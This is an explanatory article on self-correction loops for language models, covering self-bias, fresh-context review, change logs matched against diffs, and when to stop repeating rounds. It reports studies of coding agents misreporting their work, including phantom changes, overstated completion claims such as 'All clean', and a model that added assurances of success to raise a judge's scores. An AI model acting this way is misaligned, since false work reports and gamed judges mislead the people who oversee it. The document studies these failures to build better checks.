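The reasoning models' results suggest that training can produce self-correction. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced an early method for this, SCoRe, in 2024. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, describes SCoRe as a two-stage approach. The researchers also found that a model trained on a fixed collection of errors may correct its own errors poorly, because its errors differ from those in the collection.

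In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues tested that problem on simpler tasks. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on multiplication of four-digit numbers and on small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training examples, a program replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones. Each wrong step was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They also trained a second version of each model on correct solutions only.

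The models learned to catch planted errors but missed most natural ones. Qwen flagged 94% of planted Sudoku errors and only 8% of natural ones. Gemma flagged 83% of planted multiplication errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen did better on multiplication, where it flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original mistake, sometimes right after stating that it had made one.

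This isn't because the planted errors were unrealistic. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate 10,000 wrong steps, which reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. They conclude that the result depends on the match between an error and the context in which the model makes it. A planted error interrupts a solution that was going well, whereas a natural error is the step to which the model gave the highest probability, and it may do so again when it re-checks.

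The April date would be this kind of natural error. Whatever led the adjuster to choose April will probably also lead the same model to accept it when re-checking.

The experiment has limits. The natural errors came from the version of each model trained only on correct solutions, so they weren't strictly the tested model's own. A model also had to flag the error in the very next step, and recovering later did not count. Even so, the results make Tsui's 76% improvement look less certain, because Tsui measured it on planted errors. However, Tsui's examples came from a reasoning model that had corrected itself as it worked, and they may teach a more general habit than a program's insertions do.

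Results for 2026 models are mixed. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra introduced almost as many errors as it corrected when it reviewed its design choices. Recovering from a mistake while working on a problem seems to be a different skill from judging finished work, and reasoning training has mostly improved the first.

### Models that overrate their own work

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how models judge their finished work. They define self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and the score the output deserves:

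self-bias = average of (model's score − true score)

In one experiment, six models spent ten rounds refining translations, sentences built from required words, and solutions to mathematics problems. The loop kept a new version only if the model scored it higher than the previous one.

For translation, scores ran from −25, for a text with many serious errors, to 0, for a perfect one. A graduate student rated 50 translations from Yoruba into English, before refinement and after ten rounds. Compared with those ratings, three models overrated their work by these amounts:

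| | First version | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The ratings showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, the source described mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it, and its two refinements changed little except the phrasing. GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after. Fluency did improve over the rounds on an automatic measure, so a reader might well have trusted the last version more than the first.

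Liangming Pan, one of the paper's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM that self-bias grows "stronger and stronger" with more rounds. The measured gap does grow, but it could do so without the model increasingly favouring its own writing. Any validator scores some texts too high and others too low, and a loop that keeps whichever version scores highest will tend to keep those scored too high.

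Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. Xu and colleagues had LLaMA2-7B write several translations and pick the one it rated highest. The overrating rose from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32, even though no refinement took place. A separate validator model could show the same effect if the loop used its scores to choose among versions, so the final re-check is safer with a validator that had no part in that choice.

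There is also some evidence of real favouritism. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to reword 100 translations that a separate system had produced. The reworded versions were worse by the automatic measure, but the models scored them higher than the originals. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals.

Using a larger model and giving it accurate outside feedback both reduced self-bias. The largest LLaMA2 model's self-bias levelled off after about five rounds, while that of the two smaller ones kept growing. Outside feedback helped more, and with it GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice almost completely. However, the feedback came from a system that had access to a correct translation, which a loop in real use wouldn't have.

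### A fresh context

If a model is lenient when it judges its own work in the same conversation, the simplest remedy is to have it judge the work in a new one. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with code. Models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The project's own tests showed which fixes worked. Each model rated its fix in the same reply, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the fix appeared in the user's message.

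The ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones best in a new conversation, where a randomly chosen working fix had a 0.99 chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. That chance fell to 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same reply. Ratings of faulty fixes rose more than ratings of working ones, so a loop that accepts everything above a fixed rating will let more faulty work through. In a related test with insecure code, one of the self-rating formats made approval five times as likely.

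Hiding the author's name made little difference. When Khullar and colleagues stated in a new conversation that the code was the model's own, or another model's, the average rating usually moved by less than half a point out of ten. The ratings depended instead on whether the code appeared in the model's own turn. *The Self-Correction Illusion* reported a benefit from presenting a claim as someone else's, but it tested few cases. Leaving out the author's name does no harm, but it is not a reliable fix if the text stays in the model's own turn.

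Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not reliably reduce the leniency either. The leniency mostly disappeared when a model rated another model's code, even when the format implied that the rater had written it. A re-check tested on a fixed set of errors made by others can therefore perform better in the test than it will on the loop's own edits. Audits with planted errors have the same problem.

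These were short exchanges with simple prompts. A closer approximation to reviewing documents is the experiment in Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*. It used 30 texts by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions:

| | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error |
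|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| New session, text and original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

In a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false reports, the new session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004) but not a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over the single review too, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that the records of one same-session run might not be the model's unedited output. The remaining records also went through the model's host program, so they aren't fully verified.

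On this evidence, a new session is an easy precaution with an uncertain benefit, and asking the same session to look again is a poor use of a call. The low detection rates matter more than the differences between conditions. A re-check that found 27% of new errors would catch about 5 of the 20 in the 200-document example. The reviewers found about half of the factual errors in the two best conditions, but they found at most 18% of errors that concerned whether the text would work in its intended setting.

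The true rates may be somewhat better than these. A program matched the model's reports to the planted errors by line number and shared words, so it could miss a correct report that was worded differently. It also counted a report as false if the error was real but not planted.

None of these experiments plants an error in an adjuster's edit and then has the same model re-check that edit, so the evidence about re-checks is indirect. Song's errors were in finished texts, and Khullar and colleagues' models rated whole fixes, not corrections to an earlier draft. A real re-check could be less accurate if it runs in the same conversation, because the prompt then also contains the validator's report, which may direct the model's attention to the total and away from the date.

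### Another model, or a smaller thing to check

Using a different model as the validator prevents a model from rating its own turn, and Lu and colleagues found that validators from another family gave the largest gains. But those gains may not come from catching more errors. In Tanveer's experiment, the validator from another family missed more wrong answers than Gemini did, and helped more only because it rarely rejected right ones. A builder mainly worried about missed errors should measure recall before switching, and may do best to accept a document only when both models approve it.

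Another option is to give the validator only the passages that a diff lists, each with its replacement and the relevant part of the source. For the sales summary, that means two changes and the spreadsheet entries for both, so the validator no longer has to find one wrong word in half a page of correct text.

The research above doesn't test this remedy, but an older experiment tested models on a similarly small task. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) gave models a news article and a one-sentence summary of it. Some summaries had a date, number, name or pronoun swapped. There were 25 examples of each kind of error and 25 correct summaries. Averaged over many prompts, GPT-4 caught 75% of the swapped dates and 84% of the swapped numbers, and accepted 86% of the correct summaries. The average language model in the test caught fewer than half of the swapped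 dates and fewer than half of the swapped numbers.

SummaC, a small program built to compare summaries with their sources, caught every swapped date and number and accepted 24 of the 25 correct summaries. According to the paper, its success may reflect close tuning to such simple errors. The language models in that test are all old now, but there is still no reason to use one to check a date or figure that a program can look up in the spreadsheet.

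A model still has to judge whether a change in wording keeps the same meaning. Checking changes one at a time also produces more false alarms because it requires more separate judgments, an effect Tyen and colleagues observed with single steps. A loop that makes narrow edits raises fewer false alarms because it has few changes to check.

The list of changes can't show a change that the adjuster should have made but didn't. For example, if the adjuster left a percentage based on the old total, it would be the same in both versions and would never reach the validator. So the re-check also needs a pass over the whole document, in a new session with the spreadsheet, to find unchanged statements that depend on the changed values.

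## Keeping a change log and checking it against the text

The adjuster can return its change log along with a new version of the sales summary. The log might leave out the April date, but the computed diff will include it.

A diff shows what changed in a passage but not why, so it can't connect the new total to the validator's report or show which version is right. A log can supply the reason and the connection. But if a model writes the log, the log is also model output, and nothing guarantees that it matches the edits.

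### What a log entry should contain

An entry is useful if someone who did not see the edit can find it, undo it and test the reason for it. For the corrected total, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Version 2, paragraph 1, sentence 2 | Program, from the diff |
| Old text | "total of $110,500" | Program, from the diff |
| New text | "total of $100,500" | Program, from the diff |
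| Reported error | Error 1: the total does not equal the sum | Adjuster, from the validator's numbered report |
| Evidence | Spreadsheet cells B2 to B4 | Adjuster |
| Check run | Sum of B2 to B4 is 100,500; version 2 matches | Program that ran the check |
| Not checked | Whether the cells cover the whole quarter | Validator |

The adjuster fills in only the parts of the change log that need judgment. Numbering the errors lets a program find reported errors that have no log entry and changes that don't correspond to any reported error.

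A program can also check that the evidence exists. *AtomSearch* (2026) describes a system that edits the instructions an AI agent follows. Each edit needs a specification that states what the edit should achieve and cites failed runs with the same cause, along with at least one successful run whose behaviour the edit must preserve. Before testing any edit, a program confirms that the cited runs exist and that the specification has no missing fields. This catches invented citations, but the explanation given with a real citation can still be wrong. In the sales loop, a program can confirm that cells B2 to B4 exist and contain numbers, but not that they are the right cells.

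The check field should contain the check's actual output, because a model's description of it can be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a program to check code for faults. The agent kept only one line of the output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied", and reported "All clean." The line meant only that the check had finished, and a later check found a formatting error.

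The entry also needs the version number, because a check of version 1 of the summary is not evidence about version 2. Another agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version of the software. Yang and colleagues also recommend stating what remains unverified, which goes in the last row of the table.

### How accurate model-written accounts are

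Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which usually describe their work when they submit it. Gong and colleagues flagged 406 pull requests (proposed code changes), or 1.7% of their sample, as highly inconsistent with their descriptions. Their scoring method was crude. It compared the length of the description with the amount of code changed, looked for mentions of file types the agent had not changed, and tested whether the wording suited the type of task.

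In the hand-labelled sample, the method found 54.8% of the inconsistent descriptions, and 74.2% of its flags were correct. If both rates held for the whole collection, about 301 of the 406 flags would be correct, and about 550 descriptions, or 2.4%, would be inconsistent.

Even that figure may be too low. The labelled sample deliberately covered the full range of scores, so its mix of scores differed from the whole collection's. The method left 22,841 descriptions in the collection unflagged, and if 2% of those were inconsistent, the overall rate would be about 3.3%. The method also counted partly accurate descriptions as consistent.

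In the mismatched descriptions that Gong and colleagues classified by hand, the most common faults were phantom changes (45.4%), understated scope (22.0%) and placeholder text (18.8%). The method flagged 8.7% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests and 0.4% of Devin's. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches, while understated scope made up 52.8% of Cursor's. Someone building an adjuster therefore can't assume that its rates of phantom changes and understated scope will match another adjuster's.

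Newer work that checks individual claims finds far more problems. Yang and colleagues compared the claims in 435 reports from real coding sessions with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%). Their published detection rates imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims they could judge were unfaithful. The sessions came from developers who agreed to share their logs from public projects, so results may differ for company software.

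The rates of 1.7% and 37.2% differ mostly because the two studies used different criteria. Gong and colleagues compared a whole description with broad features of the code. Yang and colleagues also counted a report as unfaithful if a single claim in it went beyond the evidence, for example if the agent said a feature would work after testing only part of it.

Misreporting is also common among the problems developers complain about. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported the status of its work. That share grew over time, although the episodes became less frequent overall. These figures exclude false reports that developers didn't notice or mention.

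The best measurement for ordinary documents comes from *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024), which gave GPT-4 a complete list of the sentence edits in each of 42 revised scientific papers and asked for a summary. The papers averaged 33 edits each. GPT-4 missed 21% of the edits, or about seven per paper, and 4% of its sentences did not accurately describe real edits. Human annotators' summaries covered 98.8% of the edits and contained no such errors.

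GPT-4 is now an old model, and summaries tend to leave things out. A request for one entry per edit might have produced a more complete record. Similarly, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) finds that coding agents describe individual commits, or saved steps in their work, precisely but struggle to summarise a whole pull request. An adjuster that logs each edit as it makes it may therefore be more accurate than one that summarises them all at the end.

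### Matching the log to the diff

If the adjuster writes its own log, a program can compare the log with the diff in four steps:

1. Compute the diff between the exact draft that the adjuster received and the version it returned.
2. Match each difference to a log entry that gives the same place, old text and new text.
3. Reject every entry that has no matching difference, and reopen the error it was supposed to fix.
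4. Send every difference that has no entry to the validator with the relevant source, and restore the old text unless the validator approves the change.

Suppose a longer draft of the sales summary contains five errors. It gives the wrong total, three percentages based on that total, and the wrong months in the heading. The adjuster's log claims to have fixed all five, and the diff contains six changes:

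| Passage | Change in the log | Change in the diff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | $110,500 to $100,500 | The same | Match |
| Online share of sales | 21% to 23% | The same | Match |
| Growth since the first quarter | 16% to 6% | The same | Match |
| Months in the heading | April–July to April–June | The same | Match |
| Southern share of sales | 33% to 36% | None | Phantom entry |
| Date of the new prices | None | 28 March to 28 April | Unlogged change |
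| Note on returns | None | "before returns" deleted | Unlogged change |

Four of the five entries are true, so the log is 80% accurate. It covers four of the six changes, or 67%. If the adjuster had logged only the new total, its log would be 100% accurate but cover only one of its six changes, or 17%, so a builder needs to track both accuracy and coverage. Yang and colleagues raise a similar concern about training, where rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out.

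The program now sends the southern share back to the adjuster, because the share is still 33% in the text. The validator checks the two unlogged changes against the spreadsheet and finds no support for either, so the program restores the March date and the deleted note on returns. The note matters as much as the date, because without it a reader could mistake the figures for sales after returns.

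Some unlogged changes are necessary corrections. If the adjuster had corrected the online share without logging the change, automatically restoring 21% would have put an error back into the summary. This is why the fourth step includes a review. The validator should receive the corrected total along with the unlogged percentage, because the percentage can't be interpreted without the total.

Matching log entries to edits is harder when the adjuster rewrites whole sentences. A word-by-word diff may list five differences for one rewritten sentence, while a sentence-by-sentence diff may combine two unrelated edits into one. The builder has to choose one unit for both the diff and the log. If that unit is the sentence, the program should compare the complete new sentence with the one in the log. Otherwise, it could accept an unlogged date change because the log has an entry about the total in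 the same sentence.

The program must also decide which old sentence became which new one. Ruan and colleagues used a simple program that did this with 95% accuracy on scientific papers, though it missed 8% of the true pairs. In this procedure, a missed pair would look like a deletion and an unrelated addition. That creates more review work but does not hide the change, because both remain in the diff.

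A builder can avoid most of this matching by having the adjuster request each replacement and letting a program make it. The program then logs exactly the edits it made. The adjuster can still skip a reported error, so the program must check that each reported error has either a log entry or an explanation of why the adjuster left the text alone.

### What an accurate log still misses

A change log can match the diff even when the text is wrong. For example, an adjuster can make the sales figures add up by incorrectly raising online sales to $32,800, then log that change accurately.

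Both records also leave out errors that were never edited, such as a wrong figure for the north that the validator missed. This is another reason for the re-check to cover the whole summary.

Claims that a change is complete can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which a developer wanted a web page to offer internet domains in a drop-down list. The agent changed one form, confirmed that the software still built, and reported "All changes are in place." But separate controls on the same page still used text boxes. A diff would have shown the agent's edits but not the controls it had missed. If an adjuster claims to have updated every percentage, a program should find all the percentages in the new version and recalculate them.

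Such claims seem far more common than phantom entries. Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 235 of them (69.3%), the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after making real edits. Only 13 (3.8%) fell into the category closest to phantom entries, in which the agent misreported whether or when an action took place or what it changed.

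Phantom changes were much more common in Gong and colleagues' sample, but many of the cases came from their scoring method, which was designed to detect mismatches with the code. A sample based on users' complaints has the opposite bias, because users notice broken software more readily than an inaccurate description. Neither percentage measures how often phantom entries occur in ordinary logs.

A model can check some of the claims that a diff can't settle. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the record of the agent's work, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. They then built a more structured detector on the same model, which extracts each claim, compares it with the record and cites the evidence for its judgment. This detector found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and was correct on 90.9%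 of the claims it flagged.

The detector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. It could also be too strict. It rejected one claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, though the command normally creates it. Yang and colleagues note that their labels may share errors with the detector, so its accuracy on other reports could be lower.

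### Explanations that make a change look better

A reason in the log can help a validator understand an edit, but a confidently worded one might make a bad edit look sound. For example, the entry "date corrected to fall within the second quarter" makes the April date seem deliberate.

Some model validators respond to wording that contains no evidence, such as the stock phrases described in *Checking the Checkers*. Yang and colleagues cite a related problem with Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the output of software tools. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate.

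But persuasion does not always work. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which fixed persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4, though structured attacks on the same judge did much better.

The evidence on people is less direct. According to Gong and colleagues, project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the 406 pull requests with highly inconsistent descriptions and 80.0% of the others. This gap is weak evidence that people notice bad descriptions, because 234 of the 406 came from Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. For Cursor, the acceptance rates were 67.7% and 73.3%, a difference that could easily be chance.

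None of these studies compared reviews of the same edit with and without an explanation, so the effect of a log's reasons on a re-check is unknown. A simple precaution is to first give the validator only the old text, the new text and the source, and record its verdict. The loop can then show it the adjuster's reason if the purpose of the edit is unclear. Without that reason, for instance, the validator may mistake an April sales forecast for an error when the sentence is meant to compare the forecast with actual sales.

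### Warning, verifying and auditing

In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) built and tested InkSync, a text editor that keeps a record of edits for a human author. A model suggests each edit by giving the exact old text, its replacement and a flag for whether the replacement adds new information. If the old text does not appear in the draft, the program discards the suggestion. When the author accepts an edit, the program makes the replacement and keeps track of the new text.

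InkSync uses this record to warn the author when an edit adds information, suggest search queries for verifying it, and later highlight all the text that came from the model so that an auditor can check it. Deciding whether an edit adds information is easier than deciding whether the information is true. GPT-4's flags matched the researchers' labels for 195 of 200 edits.

To test the three stages, the researchers asked 35 people to customise emails for a fictional travel agency and instructed the model to introduce subtle factual errors into about half of its replies. Participants kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate edits when they had neither warnings nor help with verification, and 43.5% when they had both.

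In Laban and colleagues' study, the share of inaccurate edits that participants accepted fell from 76.6% to 56.5%. That is a reduction of about a quarter, not the 44% reduction in accepted errors that they report. Some of the drop may have come from practice or growing suspicion, if participants did the tasks in the order the paper lists them.

Participants then audited emails from the earlier tasks. When the author had used warnings and verification, the author's checks and the audit together prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits. The audit therefore caught roughly half of the errors the author had missed. About a quarter of the inaccurate edits remained undetected, even though participants had an exact record of which text to check and the errors were unusually frequent.

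The flag for new information could also save work in an automatic loop, because a spelling correction needs little checking while a changed date needs a source. In the sales loop, the program could flag any new number, date or name without calling a model. This rule would catch the April date but not the deleted note on returns, so deletions need a separate rule.

### Logs of rejected edits

A loop can also record the edits it rejected, so the adjuster doesn't propose them again. Several systems from 2026 do this while improving a "skill", a set of written instructions for an AI agent. They edit the instructions repeatedly and measure how well the agent performs with each version.

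*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) accepts a new version of the instructions only if it scores higher than the current one on a separate set of tasks. Otherwise, the system logs the rejected edits and the drop in score, and the model receives this log when it proposes further edits. A program also records whether it applied or skipped each edit, so a developer can trace any change in the final instructions.

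Removing the log of rejected edits lowered the final scores on three benchmarks:

| | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions answered from search results) | 87.1 | 85.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet tasks) | 77.5 | 72.9 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (mathematics) | 61.3 | 58.9 |

These differences may be partly due to chance. In another table in the paper, a run with the same limit of four edits per step scored 56.5 on the mathematics benchmark instead of 61.3, a gap twice as large as the apparent benefit of the log.

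*MOSCOPT* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) records why each edit failed and keeps a longer-term summary of what has worked. Replacing this editing method with a simpler one that reflects on failures and then edits lowered the average score from 74.1 to 68.5. The comparison removed the log of rejected edits and the long-term summary together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

A log of rejected edits is only as reliable as the decisions it records. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) examined 43 edits made with a DeepSeek model and found that only one changed the agent's success rate by more than random variation, yet the systems had kept 21. If most differences in score are noise, a log will mark many harmless or useful edits as failures, and the model will learn to avoid them. Recording the number of test tasks along with the change in score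 would let a program leave out the least reliable results.

A loop that corrects a single document usually has no such score, so its rejections come from the validator. If the validator wrongly rejects the correct total, a log entry such as "do not change the total to $100,500" would steer the adjuster away from the right answer in every later round. So the log needs the same evidence for rejected edits as for accepted ones. An entry such as "28 April rejected: the spreadsheet gives 28 March" is safe to pass on because a program can check the date against the spreadsheet.

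## How many rounds to run

In each round, the adjuster can fix remaining errors or introduce new ones. In the sales loop, a second round might restore the March date, but a third might change a figure that the first two had left alone. A builder can measure the correction and corruption rates in one pass and use them to make a first estimate of the result of repeated rounds.

### Repeating the same pass

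If a share p of outputs is right before a round, the equation for a single pass can be rewritten as:

accuracy after the next round = p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c

If c and γ stay the same, applying the formula again gives the accuracy after each later round. The results approach

limit = c/(c + γ)

This is the same break-even accuracy as for a single pass. Each round covers a fraction c + γ of the remaining distance to it. This table continues the earlier example, which starts from 90% accuracy with a correction rate of 30%:

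| | Corruption rate 2% | Corruption rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| After 1 round | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.0% | 89.0% |
| After 3 rounds | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| After 5 rounds | 93.2% | 88.5% |
| Limit | 93.75% | 88.2% |

Under these assumptions, a loop that gains accuracy in its first round keeps gaining, by less each time, and a loop that loses accuracy keeps losing it. The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so the loop with the 4% corruption rate would also bring a generator that starts at 60% up to 88.2%.

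Texts can keep changing after accuracy levels off. At the limit of 93.75%, each further round over 1,000 documents would fix about 19 and spoil about 19 others.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and tested it with eight models, most of them small and all now old. They estimated both rates from one round of showing the model its previous answer and asking the question again. The predicted curve closely matched the results of five real rounds. Llama 3 8B always converged to about the same accuracy, even when they varied its starting accuracy from 0% to 100% by choosing which answers it received. When the prompt included "Are you sure?", the same model's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell towards a lower limit.

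The limit on accuracy depends on the model, prompt and set of questions, although Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" because accuracy can't pass that limit. If a pass never spoils a right answer, the limit is 100% for any correction rate above zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled no right answers on the logic puzzles that Stav and colleagues used.

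A loop may also run different operations in sequence, such as a rewrite followed by a fact-check. *Correction and Corruption* measured the rates of two operations separately on generated mathematics problems, then combined them. Within the same sample, the combined rates were close on average to the rates measured when the two were run in sequence. Combining rates this way works only if knowing whether an answer is right is enough to predict what the next operation will do to it.

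### Why later rounds fix less

The correction rate is an average over easy and hard errors. The first round fixes many of the easy ones, so the errors left for the second round are harder on average, and the rate falls even if the model's behavior doesn't change.

Suppose 100 drafts are wrong. Each round has a 55% chance of fixing a draft in one half and a 5% chance of fixing a draft in the other. The first round fixes 30 drafts, or 30%. The second fixes about 15 of the remaining 70, or 21%, and the third about 8 of 55, or 14%. A builder who assumed a constant 30% would expect 66 fixed drafts after three rounds but get 53. The corruption rate can also fall, because the right answers that a model is most likely to change tend to go wrong first.

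Code repair shows the decline clearly. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, had seven models write short Python programs for two sets of problems, HumanEval and MBPP. If a program failed its tests, the model received the program and the error message and tried again, up to four times. Adding up the results for all seven models gives the following counts:

| Repair round | HumanEval: still failing | Fixed in this round | MBPP: still failing | Fixed in this round |
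|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 (34%) | 612 | 278 (45%) |
| 2 | 151 | 21 (14%) | 334 | 64 (19%) |
| 3 | 130 | 16 (12%) | 270 | 36 (13%) |
| 4 | 114 | 4 (4%) | 234 | 9 (4%) |

If each round had fixed 34% of the remaining HumanEval failures, four rounds would have fixed 81% of them, but they fixed 52%. Programs that used an undefined name were the easiest to repair, at about 77%. Programs that ran but gave the wrong result were the hardest on HumanEval, at about 45%, partly because the error message gave little information about the cause. The loop did not change passing programs, so these counts contain no corruptions. The counts may overstate the corrections, since the tests that supplied the error messages also decided the final score.

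Models level off after different numbers of rounds. According to *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over the rounds, while other models stopped improving early.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026), a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ten repair attempts per program. The first attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests that each program passed. By then, the programs that eventually recovered were 46 percentage points ahead of those that never did.

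When the model received only a critique of its latest program, it repeated the same wrong program for all ten attempts in about 38% of the unrecovered cases. When it received the full history of earlier attempts, it did so in about 49%. The history did not improve the recovery rate overall, and on the hardest set of problems it lowered the rate by 7.5 points. A prompt full of failed programs may encourage the model to write similar ones. A long history is therefore worth testing before including it by default, though a short list of verified facts from earlier rounds might still help.

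Li's results look much more favourable to extra rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its wrong answers in a single pass and 68% when it could verify and solve again for up to three rounds. For Claude 3 Haiku, the rates were 29% and 61%. But Li tested only wrong answers, so these rates don't measure how often extra rounds would make initially right answers wrong.

### Models that gain and models that lose

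Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, turn the break-even condition into a rule for deciding whether to run another round. The loop should continue only if

c/γ > p/(1 − p)

With the rates of 30% and 2% from the earlier example, c/γ is 15. After one round, accuracy is 91.2% and the right side is about 10.4, so another round should help. With a corruption rate of 4%, c/γ is 7.5, which is below the right side's starting value of 9, so the loop should not run. Because the rates change between rounds, a builder has to measure them on a test set for each round.

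Liu and Meng tested seven models on grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini did not change. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Repeated review therefore does not always help a more capable model.

The three models that avoided a loss had corruption rates below 0.5%, which Liu and Meng describe as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful self-correction. Seven models are too few to establish a general boundary, and the break-even condition implies that none exists, because the limit depends on a model's accuracy and correction rate. The highest harmless corruption rate is about 0.5% at 95% accuracy and a correction rate of 10%, but 3.3% at 90% accuracy and a correction rate of 30%.

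Liu and Meng also tried a prompt that has the model verify its answer before revising it. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can lower the score by at most two points in one round, so if that was the rate per round, the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The new prompt made the loop harmless, but a gain of 0.2 points doesn't justify the extra calls for most builders. Liu and Meng similarly conclude that prompting can prevent damage, but real gains require a better correction rate, which probably depends on training.

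### When to stop

A loop can stop when an outside check passes, when the answer no longer changes, or after a fixed number of rounds. It can also go back to an earlier version if a later one looks worse. These rules can be combined, and each has drawbacks.

Stopping the loop when an answer passes an outside check protects right answers from further editing, but if a wrong answer passes, the loop stops and more rounds can't fix it. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a model translates a problem into a logic program, a solver runs the program, and the model revises it. Revision raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%, but 86 of the 982 results that passed with Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong (8.8%), as were 119 of 958 with o4-mini (12.4%).

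The risk of a false pass also accumulates, because every check of a wrong draft is another chance to miss the error. Suppose a validator misses 10% of wrong drafts at each check and never rejects a right one, and the adjuster fixes 30% of the drafts it receives. For 100 wrong drafts, the results would be:

| | Fixed | Passed with an error | Still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two repairs, each followed by a check | 44 | 20 | 36 |
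| After unlimited repairs and checks | 73 | 27 | 0 |

The validator misses 10% of errors at each check, but a loop that runs until everything passes releases 27% of the wrong drafts. Stopping after two repairs leaves 36 drafts for a person, who knows they need attention. A validator program that always misses the same errors would behave differently, but the adjuster could still replace an error that the program catches with one that it misses.

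A loop may never end if the model decides when to stop. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) studied loops in which a model looks for bugs and fixes them until it finds no more. In some of them, the model kept fixing bugs that didn't exist. This happened more often when the model made small separate edits than when it rewrote whole files. Small edits still do less damage to the surrounding text, so capping the number of rounds is a better remedy than going back to full rewrites.

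A pass in a late round is also weaker evidence of correctness than a pass in the first. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became worse at judging their own answers over successive rounds, and that correction guided by those judgments broke more answers than it fixed. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), solutions that passed their first check were right more often than those that passed only after correction. This must be partly because harder problems stay in the loop longer. Builders can record the round in which each document passed and send the late ones for closer review.

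An unchanged answer is an easily checked sign that the loop is stuck, but not evidence that the answer is right. In Arimbur's set-up, the model always produced its most probable output and received only the problem, its last program and the error message. If it returned the same program, the next prompt would be identical and so, in principle, would the next reply, so stopping at the first repeat loses almost nothing. If a model samples its replies randomly, a later attempt may still differ, but the programs that stayed the same for ten attempts suggest that waiting for a change often wastes calls.

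A fixed limit guarantees that the loop ends, and a low one usually loses little of the improvement. Arimbur's models achieved 76 to 95% of their four-round improvement after two rounds. In *CyberCorrect*, accuracy was 73.4% with a maximum of one round, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four. Some successes do come late, as when Llama 3.1 8B got one HumanEval problem wrong three times before solving it in the third repair round.

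### Overshoot, oscillation and going back

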